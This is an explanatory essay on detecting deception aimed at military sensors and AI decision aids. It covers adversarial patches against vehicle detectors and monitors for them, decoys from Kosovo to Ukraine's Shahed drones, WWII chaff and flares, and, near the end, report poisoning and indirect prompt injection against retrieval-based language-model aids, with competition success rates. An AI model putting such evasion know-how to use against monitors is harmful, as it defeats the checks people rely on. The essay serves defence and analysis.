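ARMOR retrains the detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds and patches of random noise on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car and ignore whatever is stuck to it. The other defences, including one that searches for patches and blanks them out, fell to scores between 0.14 and 0.30 against the adapted pattern. Even these low scores may overstate how well those defences work, because the researchers adapted the pattern to the detector but not to the filters in front of it. ARMOR did much better,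 but the most damaging pattern still pushed its average score just below the reporting threshold. The researchers did not print any of the adapted patterns, and the camera was much closer to its targets than a high-flying surveillance drone would be.

Against the adapted pattern, the retrained detector had an average precision of 0.95 out of 1, which means that cars still mostly scored higher than everything else in the images. An operator could therefore have recovered many of the cars that fell below the detection threshold by lowering it. That might work on one quiet street, but across a city it would probably produce far more false detections.

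ARMOR raises no alarm, since it only tries to keep the detector's output correct. A monitor could run the ordinary detector and ARMOR side by side and raise an alarm when only one of them detects a car. The averages in the table suggest that this would often catch a pattern made for the original detector, although Wang and colleagues did not test it. The second model should differ from the first as much as possible. A pattern made for the large detector YOLOv3 cut a retrained copy's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36, but cut the confidence of a small detector with a newer design only from 0.66 to 0.55. To pass the check, the opponent needs a pattern that fools both models, which takes more computing and more knowledge of the defender's models. A dummy launcher passes without this extra work, because two good models will both label it a launcher.

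Defences that search for patches can also raise false alarms. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a trial with 30 printed patterns and 540 frames, photographed with a phone from three to nine metres away. PAD, a defence that had done well on digital images, tended to mistake people for patches. In a targeting aid, this could be worse than missing a vehicle, because a filter that blanks out people could remove civilians from the picture before anyone counts them.

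### Comparing frames and viewing angles

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer* recommends an untested defence, checking whether detections in aerial video stay consistent over time. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a general tool for such checks, described in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*. It stores every input with the model's answer. When a new input arrives, it searches for earlier inputs that were nearly identical but received a different answer. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to a person.

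Suppose an aid labels a vehicle "truck" in one frame and "launcher" in the next, although the drone has hardly moved. At least one label is wrong, and the monitor can detect the error without knowing which label is correct. For large models, the check takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. That is too slow for every frame of a video, but checking one frame every few seconds would often be enough. Gupta and colleagues tested their monitor on standard benchmarks, so its false-alarm rate on drone video is unknown. Shadows, dust and passing trees will also make labels change when the adversary has done nothing.

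A check for consistent answers across frames will miss a solid dummy or a pattern that hides a vehicle in every frame. To catch dummies, a monitor has to compare views taken from different angles or at different times. Two pictures from different angles reveal an object's height, so they expose a silhouette painted on the ground. An opponent can respond with an inflatable or wooden model, which costs more to make and transport. Repeated imaging can reveal that a supposed launcher hasn't moved for a week. To pass that check, the opponent needs crews to move the dummies, preferably when real launchers would move.

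### Visible, thermal and radar images together

Camouflage often leaves a vehicle visible but hard to identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested a detector on web photographs of military vehicles under foliage, nets and multispectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The detector had more trouble telling similar vehicles apart than finding them. Vehicles look much smaller in aerial images, which makes finding them difficult too.

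Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, fitted a drone with cameras that record 25 narrow bands of colour, the polarization of light, and heat. A vehicle painted to match its surroundings may still have a warm engine, and a cover that hides the heat may reflect light differently from grass. The software runs a separate detector on each kind of image and looks for overlaps between the boxes they draw around possible vehicles. On 3,726 sets of images, in which each vehicle filled at most about 0.03% of the picture, it took 16 milliseconds and achieved a mean average precision of 82.7%, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false detections and so isn't a detection rate. The vehicles' camouflage had not been adapted to the system.

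A monitor looking for dummies can make the same comparison and treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose an ordinary camera has found 100 real launchers. A thermal camera confirms 90% of them and misses the rest because their engines are cold. Radar also confirms 90% and misses the rest because they stand beside metal sheds. If these failures are independent, a monitor that raises an alarm when either sensor fails to confirm a launcher will falsely flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of them. If it raises an alarm only when both fail, it will falsely flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but a cold plywood dummy with a metal reflector will then pass because radar confirms it.

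Disagreement also has two opposite explanations. An object that looks like a launcher but gives off no heat may be a dummy or a real launcher under a thermal cover. If the aid discarded every such object, an opponent could protect real launchers by making them look like bad decoys. The alarm is therefore a reason to collect more evidence before deciding whether to delete the target.

A radar classifier can also confirm a sighting for the wrong reason, such as the ground around the vehicle. *MSTAR*, a collection of radar images of vehicles that two US defence agencies released in the late 1990s, has the same background clutter in its training and test images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers removed the clutter and left the vehicle, and to 27% when they hid the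 vehicle and left the clutter. Another classifier reached 97.2% using only the vehicle's part of the image, so that part contains enough information to identify the vehicle. The first classifier had apparently learned to depend on the surrounding ground. If an opponent replaced a real tank with a dummy on the same spot, such a classifier might still report a tank.

### Tracks, berms and a barn in Kosovo

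A real launcher leaves tracks, needs a crew and receives fuel and missiles. A monitor can look for signs of these and raise an alarm if a launcher appears in an undisturbed field. Such evidence can be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion, as one bombing in 1999 showed.

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days that spring in response to Serbian attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes flying the A-10, an American ground-attack aircraft, in the campaign. On 12 May he was searching for tanks near the village of Viti, where intelligence reports had placed them. He saw a long metal barn, empty earth banks of the kind Serbian tanks used for cover, and muddy tracks leading from the banks to the barn. The day before, a drone had detected Serbian vehicles entering a similar building elsewhere. Haun got permission to attack, and he and two Turkish aircraft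 bombed the barn.

Eleven years later Haun visited the farm. The tanks had used the barn, but they had left the day before the attack. The farmer and his wife had then moved in a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. The couple were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, and they survived. Haun writes that none of the indications was wrong. Nobody had tried to deceive him, but an opponent could easily produce the same evidence by parking a real tank at a site for a night and leaving a dummy in its place.

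The result of the strike misled Haun as well. The barn gave off pale yellowish-green smoke, like the building that other A-10s had attacked the day before. Those pilots had reported secondary explosions, which suggest that a target contained ammunition or fuel. Haun counted the strike as a success for more than a decade.

### Counting tanks after the war

The same problem affected NATO's assessment of the whole campaign. Serbian troops hid their vehicles and set out decoys, including the fake guns described in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*. Pilots generally stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire, and Haun says that decoys were hard to distinguish from real targets at that height. After the war, several people counted the tanks that NATO had hit:

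| Who counted | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US military leaders, last days of the war | about 150 | Half of 300 tanks, said to be destroyed |
| NATO, as Serbian forces withdrew | 110 | Tanks hit |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | Tanks and self-propelled guns hit, including 26 destroyed |
| NATO's survey on the ground | 26 | Wrecks of 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns |
| Serbian commander, according to Haun | 13 | Tanks lost |
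| General Pavković, according to The Independent | 7 | Tanks lost by the Third Army |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* defends the count of 26 by arguing that self-propelled guns look like tanks, so pilots would have reported them as tanks. The larger dispute is about the other 67 vehicles in NATO's September figure, for which inspectors found no wreck.

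NATO had a team of 200 people review just under 2,000 of its pilots' claims, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue*. The team counted a strike as successful only if other evidence supported the pilot's report. That evidence could be cockpit video, aerial photographs, interviews with air controllers or an inspection on the ground. Most of these sources had the same view from above as the pilot, so a dummy that the pilot had mistaken for a tank could easily look like a burning tank to the reviewers.

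The Independent reported how NATO classified 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Inspectors confirmed 26 on site and validated 67 from several sources. They attributed 19 to duplicate reports, could not confirm 60 and identified nine as strikes on decoys. Known decoys account for 5% of the claims, or 38% if all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys. Some of the 67 validated strikes may have hit decoys too. Even with ground inspections, NATO could not establish how often the decoys had worked.

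Counting wrecks, by contrast, can understate losses, because an army can remove damaged vehicles. Villagers told Haun that Serbian or NATO troops had towed away several vehicles that A-10s had hit, but one NATO team looked for drag marks and found none. Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 in 2000 under arms-control rules, but these figures came from the army whose losses were in dispute. The number of tanks destroyed was probably much closer to 26 than to 150, though it is unclear how many others were damaged.

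The decoys could fool both NATO's target identification and its damage assessment, so the assessment was not an independent check on the identification. The launcher monitor described earlier, which inspects five strike sites a day, would have the same weakness if its second sensor could not distinguish burnt plywood from burnt steel. The monitor must also inspect the sites before the enemy clears them. NATO's inspectors went out in July, weeks after the bombing had stopped.

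Haun defends the pilots who hit decoys. They had few targets and plenty of bombs, so they often struck whatever they found, and if a target vanished when hit, they concluded it had probably been a decoy. Haun adds that counting destroyed tanks is a poor way to measure success, since an army that fears air attack will hide its tanks. But both arguments depend on having bombs to spare, and Haun acknowledges that decoys may matter more when forces rely on a limited number of expensive precision weapons.

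### From tyres on bombers to army doctrine

In 2023 commercial satellite pictures showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise it. The pictures can't show whether the tyres ever protected a bomber from a weapon. In principle, the tyres would be easy to counter. An out-of-distribution detector should flag them, and a few hundred pictures of tyre-covered aircraft might be enough to retrain the classifier.

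Dummy launchers in Ukraine have produced clearer results, though against human observers rather than AI. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, apparently because Russian drone crews mistook them for real launchers. The count comes from Ukraine, which built the dummies.

By 2026 armies were planning for deception on a larger scale. *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that General Bruno Baratz, commander of France's Future Combat Command, wants to restore some "opacity" to a battlefield under almost continuous drone surveillance. In September a French armoured brigade displayed inflatable copies of its howitzers and light armoured vehicles. Baratz also said that AI-driven analysis of multispectral images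 was beginning to reveal what lies under trees and other cover, so the dummies and the sensors are improving together. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Army's new concept of operations makes deception a primary task for uncrewed vehicles.

Some of these plans directly target software. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* that the Pentagon has asked companies to propose decoy mobile phones with AI-generated "personalities" that would imitate real people and fool an enemy's AI.

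Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) makes the fullest case for deceiving the enemy's whole chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, not only the commander at the end of it. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a false signature to work best when the enemy first meets it, because a classifier trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. Confirmed decoys are therefore valuable training data for a defender, provided that someone can confirm them more reliably than NATO did in Kosovo.

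Maurin did observe a human reaction. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk, his unit did not know whether Ukrainians or Russians held a trench. He knew the Russians were listening, so he pretended on the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, two Russian soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, came out of a bunker to search it, and a Ukrainian drone filmed them. The Russians had checked the message against an independent source, but doing so revealed their position.

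## Checking radar and infrared tracks for false targets

The Russian soldiers near Pokrovsk had to leave their bunker to check one false radio message. An air defence crew may face hundreds of doubtful radar tracks in a night, any of which could represent a bomb. Air defenders have been separating real aircraft from false ones since the 1940s, so their record is the best evidence of how long a check remains reliable once an opponent tries to defeat it.

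### Turning a physical difference into a test

A false target is usually lighter, cheaper or simpler than the real one, and sensors can often measure the difference. Metal foil drifts with the wind, while a bomber flies at about 100 metres per second. A flare released from a jet slows sharply because it is light and has no engine. It also burns hotter than the jet's exhaust, so it gives off a different mix of infrared wavelengths. A small foam drone returns a weaker radar echo than a large one unless its builders add a reflector. A false target may also behave oddly, for instance by flying straight when a real aircraft would dodge.

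To use such a difference, a monitor needs a threshold between the values expected from real targets and those expected from false ones. Suppose a radar measures a target's speed twice, one second apart, and each reading has a standard deviation of 5 metres per second. The change in speed then has a standard deviation of about 7 metres per second. In that second, a jet with its air brakes out might lose 15 metres per second and a flare might lose 100. A monitor that rejects anything losing more than 50 will hardly ever be wrong, because that threshold is five standard deviations above the jet's loss and seven below the flare's.

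If the opponent adds a small rocket motor and the flare slows by only 20 metres per second, its readings overlap with those of a jet. A threshold halfway between the typical jet and flare readings would then misclassify about 36% of jets and 36% of flares. The monitor works as before, but the motor reduces the difference it measures.

### Foil over Hamburg

The 791 British bombers that set out for Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943 dropped bundles of foil strips on the way. The British called the foil Window, and it later became known as chaff. The length of the strips suited the wavelength of Germany's Würzburg radars, so a cloud of them produced a large echo. Operators of these radars, which aimed guns and searchlights and helped guide night fighters, could no longer pick out the bombers.

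The British lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5% of the force. A year earlier they had lost 29 of 403, or 7.2%, in a raid on the same city, and at that rate they would have lost 57 in the 1943 raid. The comparison slightly overstates the foil's effect, because the earlier force included more of the older aircraft types and flew through icing on the way.

An operator who knew the radar echoes came from foil still had to find the bombers among them, so the foil could work without convincing anyone that thousands of extra bombers were coming.

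Both sides had known about the trick but had not used it for fear that the other would copy it. *Düppel considerations*, a timeline named after the German word for the foil, records that the German air ministry called for countermeasures in October 1942. In January 1943 a test station recommended investigating the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the target is moving. Germany therefore had the right idea six months before the raid but lacked the equipment to apply it.

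For a target moving towards or away from the radar at speed *v*, the change in frequency is

*f* = 2*v*/*λ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, about 0.54 metres for a Würzburg. A bomber flying straight at the radar at 100 metres per second shifts the echo by 370 hertz, while foil in a wind of 10 metres per second shifts it by 37. The best of the German filters accepted only shifts of 200 to 700 hertz, which correspond to speeds of 54 to 189 metres per second. Foil could pass only in an extreme wind.

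The filter could also reject real bombers, because it measures only motion towards or away from the radar. A bomber flying at 100 metres per second produces a Doppler shift below 200 hertz when its course is more than 57 degrees off the line to the radar. If courses were spread evenly in all directions, the filter would reject about 36% of real bombers at that speed at any moment.

The wartime report *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* counts at least six ingenious German modifications to the radar. One, called Nürnberg, turned the flicker that propellers add to an echo into a sound, so a trained operator could listen for aircraft. Accounts differ on when the first Doppler equipment arrived, with some giving the summer of 1943 and the popular history site Weapons and Warfare giving November. The best filter came late, and by January 1945 Germany had ordered 1,000 but was using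 only 40 to 50.

The Germans changed their tactics faster than their radars. Under a scheme called Wilde Sau, or "Wild Boar", pilots of single-seat day fighters looked for bombers lit up by searchlights over the target. Their eyesight was an independent channel that foil could not affect, but it was less reliable in bad weather, and rising losses and worse weather ended the scheme in 1944. Night fighters also received a new radar, the SN-2, with a wavelength that the existing foil strips did not match. This advantage lasted until July 1944, when a German crew landed a fighter carrying the radar in England by mistake and the British began dropping longer strips.

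British losses had meanwhile risen again, from an average of 3.0% over the ten days that began with the first foil raid to 5.8% in the campaign against Berlin from November 1943 to March 1944. RAF studies suggested that losses of 5% over three months would reduce a bomber force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level. The foil had therefore given the British roughly four months of light losses. German countermeasures explain only part of the rise, because flying to Berlin in winter also meant more hours over defended territory.

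### Flares and heat-seeking missiles

Heat-seeking missiles entered combat in 1958. The early ones steered towards the strongest source of infrared in view, so a flare brighter than the engine could draw them away. Engineers responded with seekers that compare two wavelengths.

The comparison works because hotter objects emit relatively more of their energy at short wavelengths. By the standard formula for heat radiation, metal at 900 kelvin emits about 1.7 times as much at 4 micrometres as at 2, while a flare at 2,200 kelvin emits about 0.2 times as much. The ratio of the two readings stays roughly the same whatever the source's size or distance, so a bigger flare of the same kind is no better as a decoy. The American Stinger missile got a version of this check in the 1980s that compares infrared with ultraviolet.

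Other seekers use rise time, which is how quickly a source brightens. A flare reaches full strength in a fraction of a second, so the seeker can treat a sudden jump in brightness as a possible flare and hold the missile's previous course for a moment. But switching on an afterburner can also cause a jump, and a missile that holds its course for too long may lose a turning aircraft, because detecting a flare does not by itself locate the aircraft.

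Flare makers responded with flares that emit a mix of wavelengths closer to a jet's, and with flares that have their own thrust and fall behind more slowly. Many newer seekers form an image that shows an aircraft's shape, while a flare appears as a blob. A flare would have to be far more elaborate to imitate that shape, and air forces have turned instead to lasers that dazzle the seeker.

Armed forces keep most success rates secret, so it is hard to say how many years each check kept working. One test result is public because John Manclark, who had commanded a secret American squadron of Soviet fighters, later described it. In the 1980s the US Air Force had a version of the Sidewinder missile that reliably ignored American flares, but in tests it chased Soviet flares recovered from Afghanistan. The missile's designers had built and tested its flare check using American flares, while the Soviet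 ones burned unevenly and differed from one another, so the check failed even though no opponent had yet studied it.

### Foam drones among the Shaheds

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. The usual version carries 50 kilograms of explosives at up to 185 kilometres per hour. In late 2022 Russian planners decided to send cheap decoys with the Shaheds, according to the Associated Press' *Operation False Target*. By November 2024 one Russian factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day.

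The two common decoys are the Gerbera, made mostly of foam, and the Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar waves back the way they came, so a small aircraft produces an echo like a Shahed's. Covert Shores' *Ukraine Decoy UAV* explains that the Parodiya has a piston engine and carries the lens in place of a warhead. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," Colonel Yurii Ihnat of Ukraine's air force told the Associated Press. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can’t stop them all* that the decoys also look and sound like Shaheds.

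A Ukrainian soldier told the same reporters that his unit learns what a drone was carrying only after shooting it down. Ukraine can therefore estimate how many decoys Russia sends, even though it cannot identify them in flight. Decoys made up more than half of all launches in November 2024 and about half the following February, according to Romanenko (2025) in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*. Using official figures, Anokhin (2026) calculates in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* that their share was around 40% in the last quarter of 2025. Figures for April 2026 in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* put it at 34%.

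### The exchange ratio in one raid

By Anokhin's count, Russia launched 653 drones on the night of 5 December 2025, and 60 of them hit something. About 300 were armed and the rest were decoys. The exchange ratio, which compares what each side spends, depends almost entirely in this attack on what Ukraine fires.

An armed Shahed costs about $50,000, according to the Associated Press. Maurin gives prices of under $10,000 for a decoy, several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile, and $2,500 for a Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone. The table assumes that a decoy costs $10,000, a missile costs $500,000, and one shot is fired at each drone.

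| | Sting drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of engaging all 653 drones | $1.6 million | $327 million |
| Part spent on the 353 decoys | $0.9 million | $177 million |
| What the decoys cost Russia | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Ukraine's spending per dollar of decoy | $0.25 | $50 |

Ukraine would spend far more than Russia in this exchange if it used missiles, even if every shot hit. With Stings it would spend less than Russia, even at three shots per drone. The decoy price is uncertain, though. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts a Gerbera at only $2,000–3,000, which would make a decoy about as cheap as a Sting and raise the cost ratio for missiles to around 200.

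The real defence was a mixture. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* points out that Ukraine also uses machine guns and false satellite signals, which are relatively cheap. CSIS found the data too vague to calculate exchange ratios, so it worked out Russia's cost per target struck instead. At the prices above, the December raid cost Russia $18.5 million for 60 hits, or about $310,000 each. Neither measure includes the damage on the ground or what Russia can learn from decoys, some of which carry cameras that show it where the air defences are.

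Suppose Ukraine had used a monitor that caught 90% of decoys and mistook 5% of armed drones for decoys. In this raid it would have marked 333 tracks as decoys, 15 of them wrongly. Ignoring all 333 would have saved $830,000 worth of Stings, or about $55,000 for each armed drone let through. A drone carrying 50 kilograms of explosives could easily do more than $55,000 of damage to a power station. If Ukraine had been firing missiles instead, the saving would have been $11 million per armed drone let through, and ignoring the marked tracks might have made sense.

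The same monitor is much more useful when interceptors are scarce, because it can help operators choose which drones to shoot first even if it is too unreliable for choosing which to ignore. If Ukraine had 500 shots and chose targets at random, 153 drones would go unopposed, about 70 of them armed. If it shot first at the 320 tracks the monitor had not marked and used the remaining 180 shots on marked ones, only about seven armed drones would go unopposed.

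### Cheaper interceptors, faster drones

Ukraine dealt with the decoys mostly by making each interception cheap. According to Sutea in *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*, the country built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and these accounted for 70% of the Shaheds destroyed in January 2026. Sutea works for a group that invests in Ukrainian defence technology.

Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* that Ukraine intercepted 91.5% of the 7,503 long-range drones Russia sent in May 2026. The number of places hit fell from 979 in October 2025 to 458, although Russia was launching more drones. Welsch credits better coordination and the interceptors, but Russian aim had also worsened. In May, 25% of the drones that got past the defences missed their targets, compared with 2% the previous autumn.

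The advantage did not last long. The interceptors relied on a network of radars, cameras and microphones, and the microphones located Shaheds by the sound of their piston engines (Meduza, *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones*, 2026). Russia then fitted jet engines to the drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched around 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and says that Ukraine's leaders failed to foresee the change. By October the figure was more than 4,000 (Rushton, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, 2026). The jets fly at up to 600 kilometres per hour, too fast for most of the existing interceptors.

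In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet drones and neutralised 91% of its slower drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jet drones and about 70 slower ones got through.

### What makes a check last

These cases mostly support the rule that a check lasts when faking the feature costs nearly as much as the real thing. The size of a radar echo is a poor feature to check because a reflector that enlarges it is cheap. Sound is no better, since a decoy needs an engine anyway and its piston engine sounds like the real target's. Colour worked for longer against flares, until flare makers found a suitable mixture.

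Speed has been the most durable check. Nothing as cheap as chaff can keep up with a bomber, and modern radars still use the Doppler effect to reject it. But cheaper small engines and autopilots have made speed cheaper to fake. A Gerbera decoy moves like a Shahed attack drone for a fifth of the price or less, so a filter that rejects chaff by its speed would let the Gerbera through. Falling prices can weaken a check in this way even if no one is trying to defeat it.

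High speed may again help crews tell armed threats from decoys. A decoy that flew at 500 kilometres per hour would need a jet engine, which would cost most of the money a decoy is meant to save. For now, a track that fast is therefore very probably armed, and crews can give it priority.

The best feature to check would be the warhead, because a decoy carrying 50 kilograms of dead weight would need an airframe and engine much like a Shahed's and would cost nearly as much. However, radar cannot measure a drone's weight. A lighter drone can climb faster, but its programmers can have it climb slowly.

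An opponent can also defeat a check by changing the real weapon instead of the fake, as Russia did with its jet-powered drones. Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* puts one jet model, the Geran-4, at over $100,000, about twice the price of the propeller version, and the faster drones lose some of the propeller version's advantages. How long a check stays useful therefore depends on both the cost of a convincing fake and what the opponent will give up to make the real weapon look different.

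Russia has also started arming the decoys. Rushton reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the enlarged Gerbera-2 carries a 25-kilogram warhead, while Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Gerbera-2 Drones with 10 kg Warhead and Incendiary Fuel Tanks* (2026) describes a version with a 10-kilogram warhead. This makes economic sense because a small warhead adds little to the cost of a decoy that is already good enough to draw fire. Even with a monitor that perfectly distinguishes a Gerbera from a Shahed, the defender can no longer tell which drone is harmless.

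Russia also uses fake missiles to make some real drones look like more important targets than they are. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia began fitting a few Shaheds with real air-to-air missiles in late 2025 and has since fitted others with fake ones.

### Machine-learned classifiers

The clearest public case of machine learning in this work is the interceptor drones. According to Meduza, they carry cameras and computers with some machine vision, and automated systems steer them in the last stage of flight. The software has to find an aircraft in the camera image and follow it. Someone has already decided to attack by then. There is no public evidence that the software can tell an armed drone from an unarmed one.

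Researchers have also trained neural networks to use the flicker that propellers and rotors add to radar echoes, mainly to tell drones from birds. Nürnberg operators listened for the same flicker. The Parodiya decoy also has a propeller, so success at telling drones from birds would not carry over to telling decoys from the drones they imitate.

Ukraine has published no error rates for software that sorts decoys from armed drones in flight. Its interception rates don't measure the software's accuracy. A program that labelled every drone in April 2026 as armed would have been wrong about a third of them, but Ukraine could still have intercepted nine in ten of all the drones.

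Ukraine may have the data for a better classifier. It tracks thousands of drones a month, and its crews can examine the wreckage of many of them, so it could match those tracks with what the drones carried. But the data would leave out drones that fell in the sea or strayed into another country, and Russia can change the next batch. A classifier trained on Gerberas from 2025 would have learned to label them harmless, but they now sometimes carry 25 kilograms of explosives.

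## Checking reports and text that feed language models

A sensor can measure a drone's speed and heat output, but a written report has no such physical properties. An intercepted order to move a battalion reads the same whether the officer meant it or sent it to deceive a listening enemy. A monitor can check what a text says and where it came from, but an adversary can falsify both.

### How a report becomes part of an answer

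*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists summarizing news, mapping public sentiment and proposing courses of action among the uses that governments and companies have suggested for military decision aids. Examples include Maven's language model and Osiris, a CIA tool that, according to Fortune (2024), writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material for thousands of analysts.

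Such a tool typically starts by transcribing and translating intercepted calls and collecting agents' reports, news articles and social media posts. It cuts the resulting text into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its subject. When an analyst asks about fuel deliveries to an airfield, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and adds them to the question. The model reads the question and the passages as one continuous text and writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

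The search selects passages by relevance and does not check whether they are true. An adversary who plants a false report on the right subject can therefore get it into the answer, and a careful analyst who read the same report might believe it too. The adversary can also hide instructions in a document. The model receives the question and the documents as one text, so it cannot reliably distinguish the analyst's request from a sentence in a document that is worded like a request.

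The answer can also look more reliable than the material behind it. During the war with Iran, an American analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like any other. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). CNN's sources described an error, but a planted report could have gone through the same steps.

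### Instructions hidden in documents

Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed these attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The competitors knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, and Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

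But an adversary can plant more than one document. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 200 would work 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Added safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%.

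Some newer models do much better. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios, according to The Decoder. But in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Failure rates also depend on the kind of document. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions in group chats worked on every model tested, while those in emails worked 2–20% of the time. A low failure rate on web pages is therefore weak evidence that an aid can safely read intercepted chats.

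A safer design assumes that some hidden instructions will work and limits the harm they can do. One model sees only the analyst's request and plans the steps. A separate model reads the untrusted documents, but it has no tools and can return only entries in a fixed form, such as a place, a date and a number of vehicles. Ordinary software passes these entries on as data and never runs them as commands. Neither model gets more permissions than its task requires, so an aid that summarises reports can't delete them or add a site to a target list. This design doesn't depend on detecting an attack, and in generative tasks mitigation may be possible even where detection is not. A hidden instruction can still make the reading model return the wrong number of vehicles, and so can a false report that contains no instruction.

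### Why three reports can be worth one

Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting aid that draws on intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts. They warn that people check less when a system merges several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. Combining sources is useful if they are independent, but it can create false confidence if they are not.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the enemy has moved a missile battery into a village. Three sources then report that it is there. Each report is five times as likely to appear if the battery is there as if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is five. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds before a report by its likelihood ratio to get the odds after it.

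A 5% probability means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. If the three reports are independent, their ratios multiply:

(1/19) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/19.

Odds of 125 to 19 are a probability of 125/(125 + 19), or about 87%.

If all three reports repeat one source, the second and third would have appeared whether the claim was true or false. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1:

(1/19) × 5 × 1 × 1 = 5/19.

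This is a probability of 5/24, or about 21%. If the analyst discovers that the enemy planted the source, even that is too high. If the enemy would have sent the report wherever the battery was, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 5%. If the enemy sends such reports mainly when they are false, the probability falls below 5%.

Analysts rarely know for certain whether reports share a source, and a small suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose each source would report the battery 50% of the time if it were there and 10% of the time if it were not, and that there is a 10% chance that all three depend on one source. The probability of getting three reports is then

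- 0.9 × 0.5³ + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1625 if the battery is there
- 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109 if it is not.

Together the reports now have a likelihood ratio of about 15 instead of 125.

| Chance that the three reports share one source | Probability that the battery is there |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 21% |

The probability falls so quickly because three independent sources would all be wrong only once in 1,000 cases. Three reports that agree on something false usually do so because they share a source.

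More agreement does not always strengthen the evidence. If the analyst asked ten sources instead of three and all ten reported the battery, the same calculation would give only 21%. Ten independent sources that each notice a battery half the time would almost never all report it, so unanimous reports suggest a shared source.

A language model can easily miss that several passages share an origin. If it receives three passages that make the same claim in different words, perhaps in different languages, it may write that several sources confirm the claim. Nothing in its input will contradict this unless the passages contain some sign of their common origin.

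### Counting origins instead of reports

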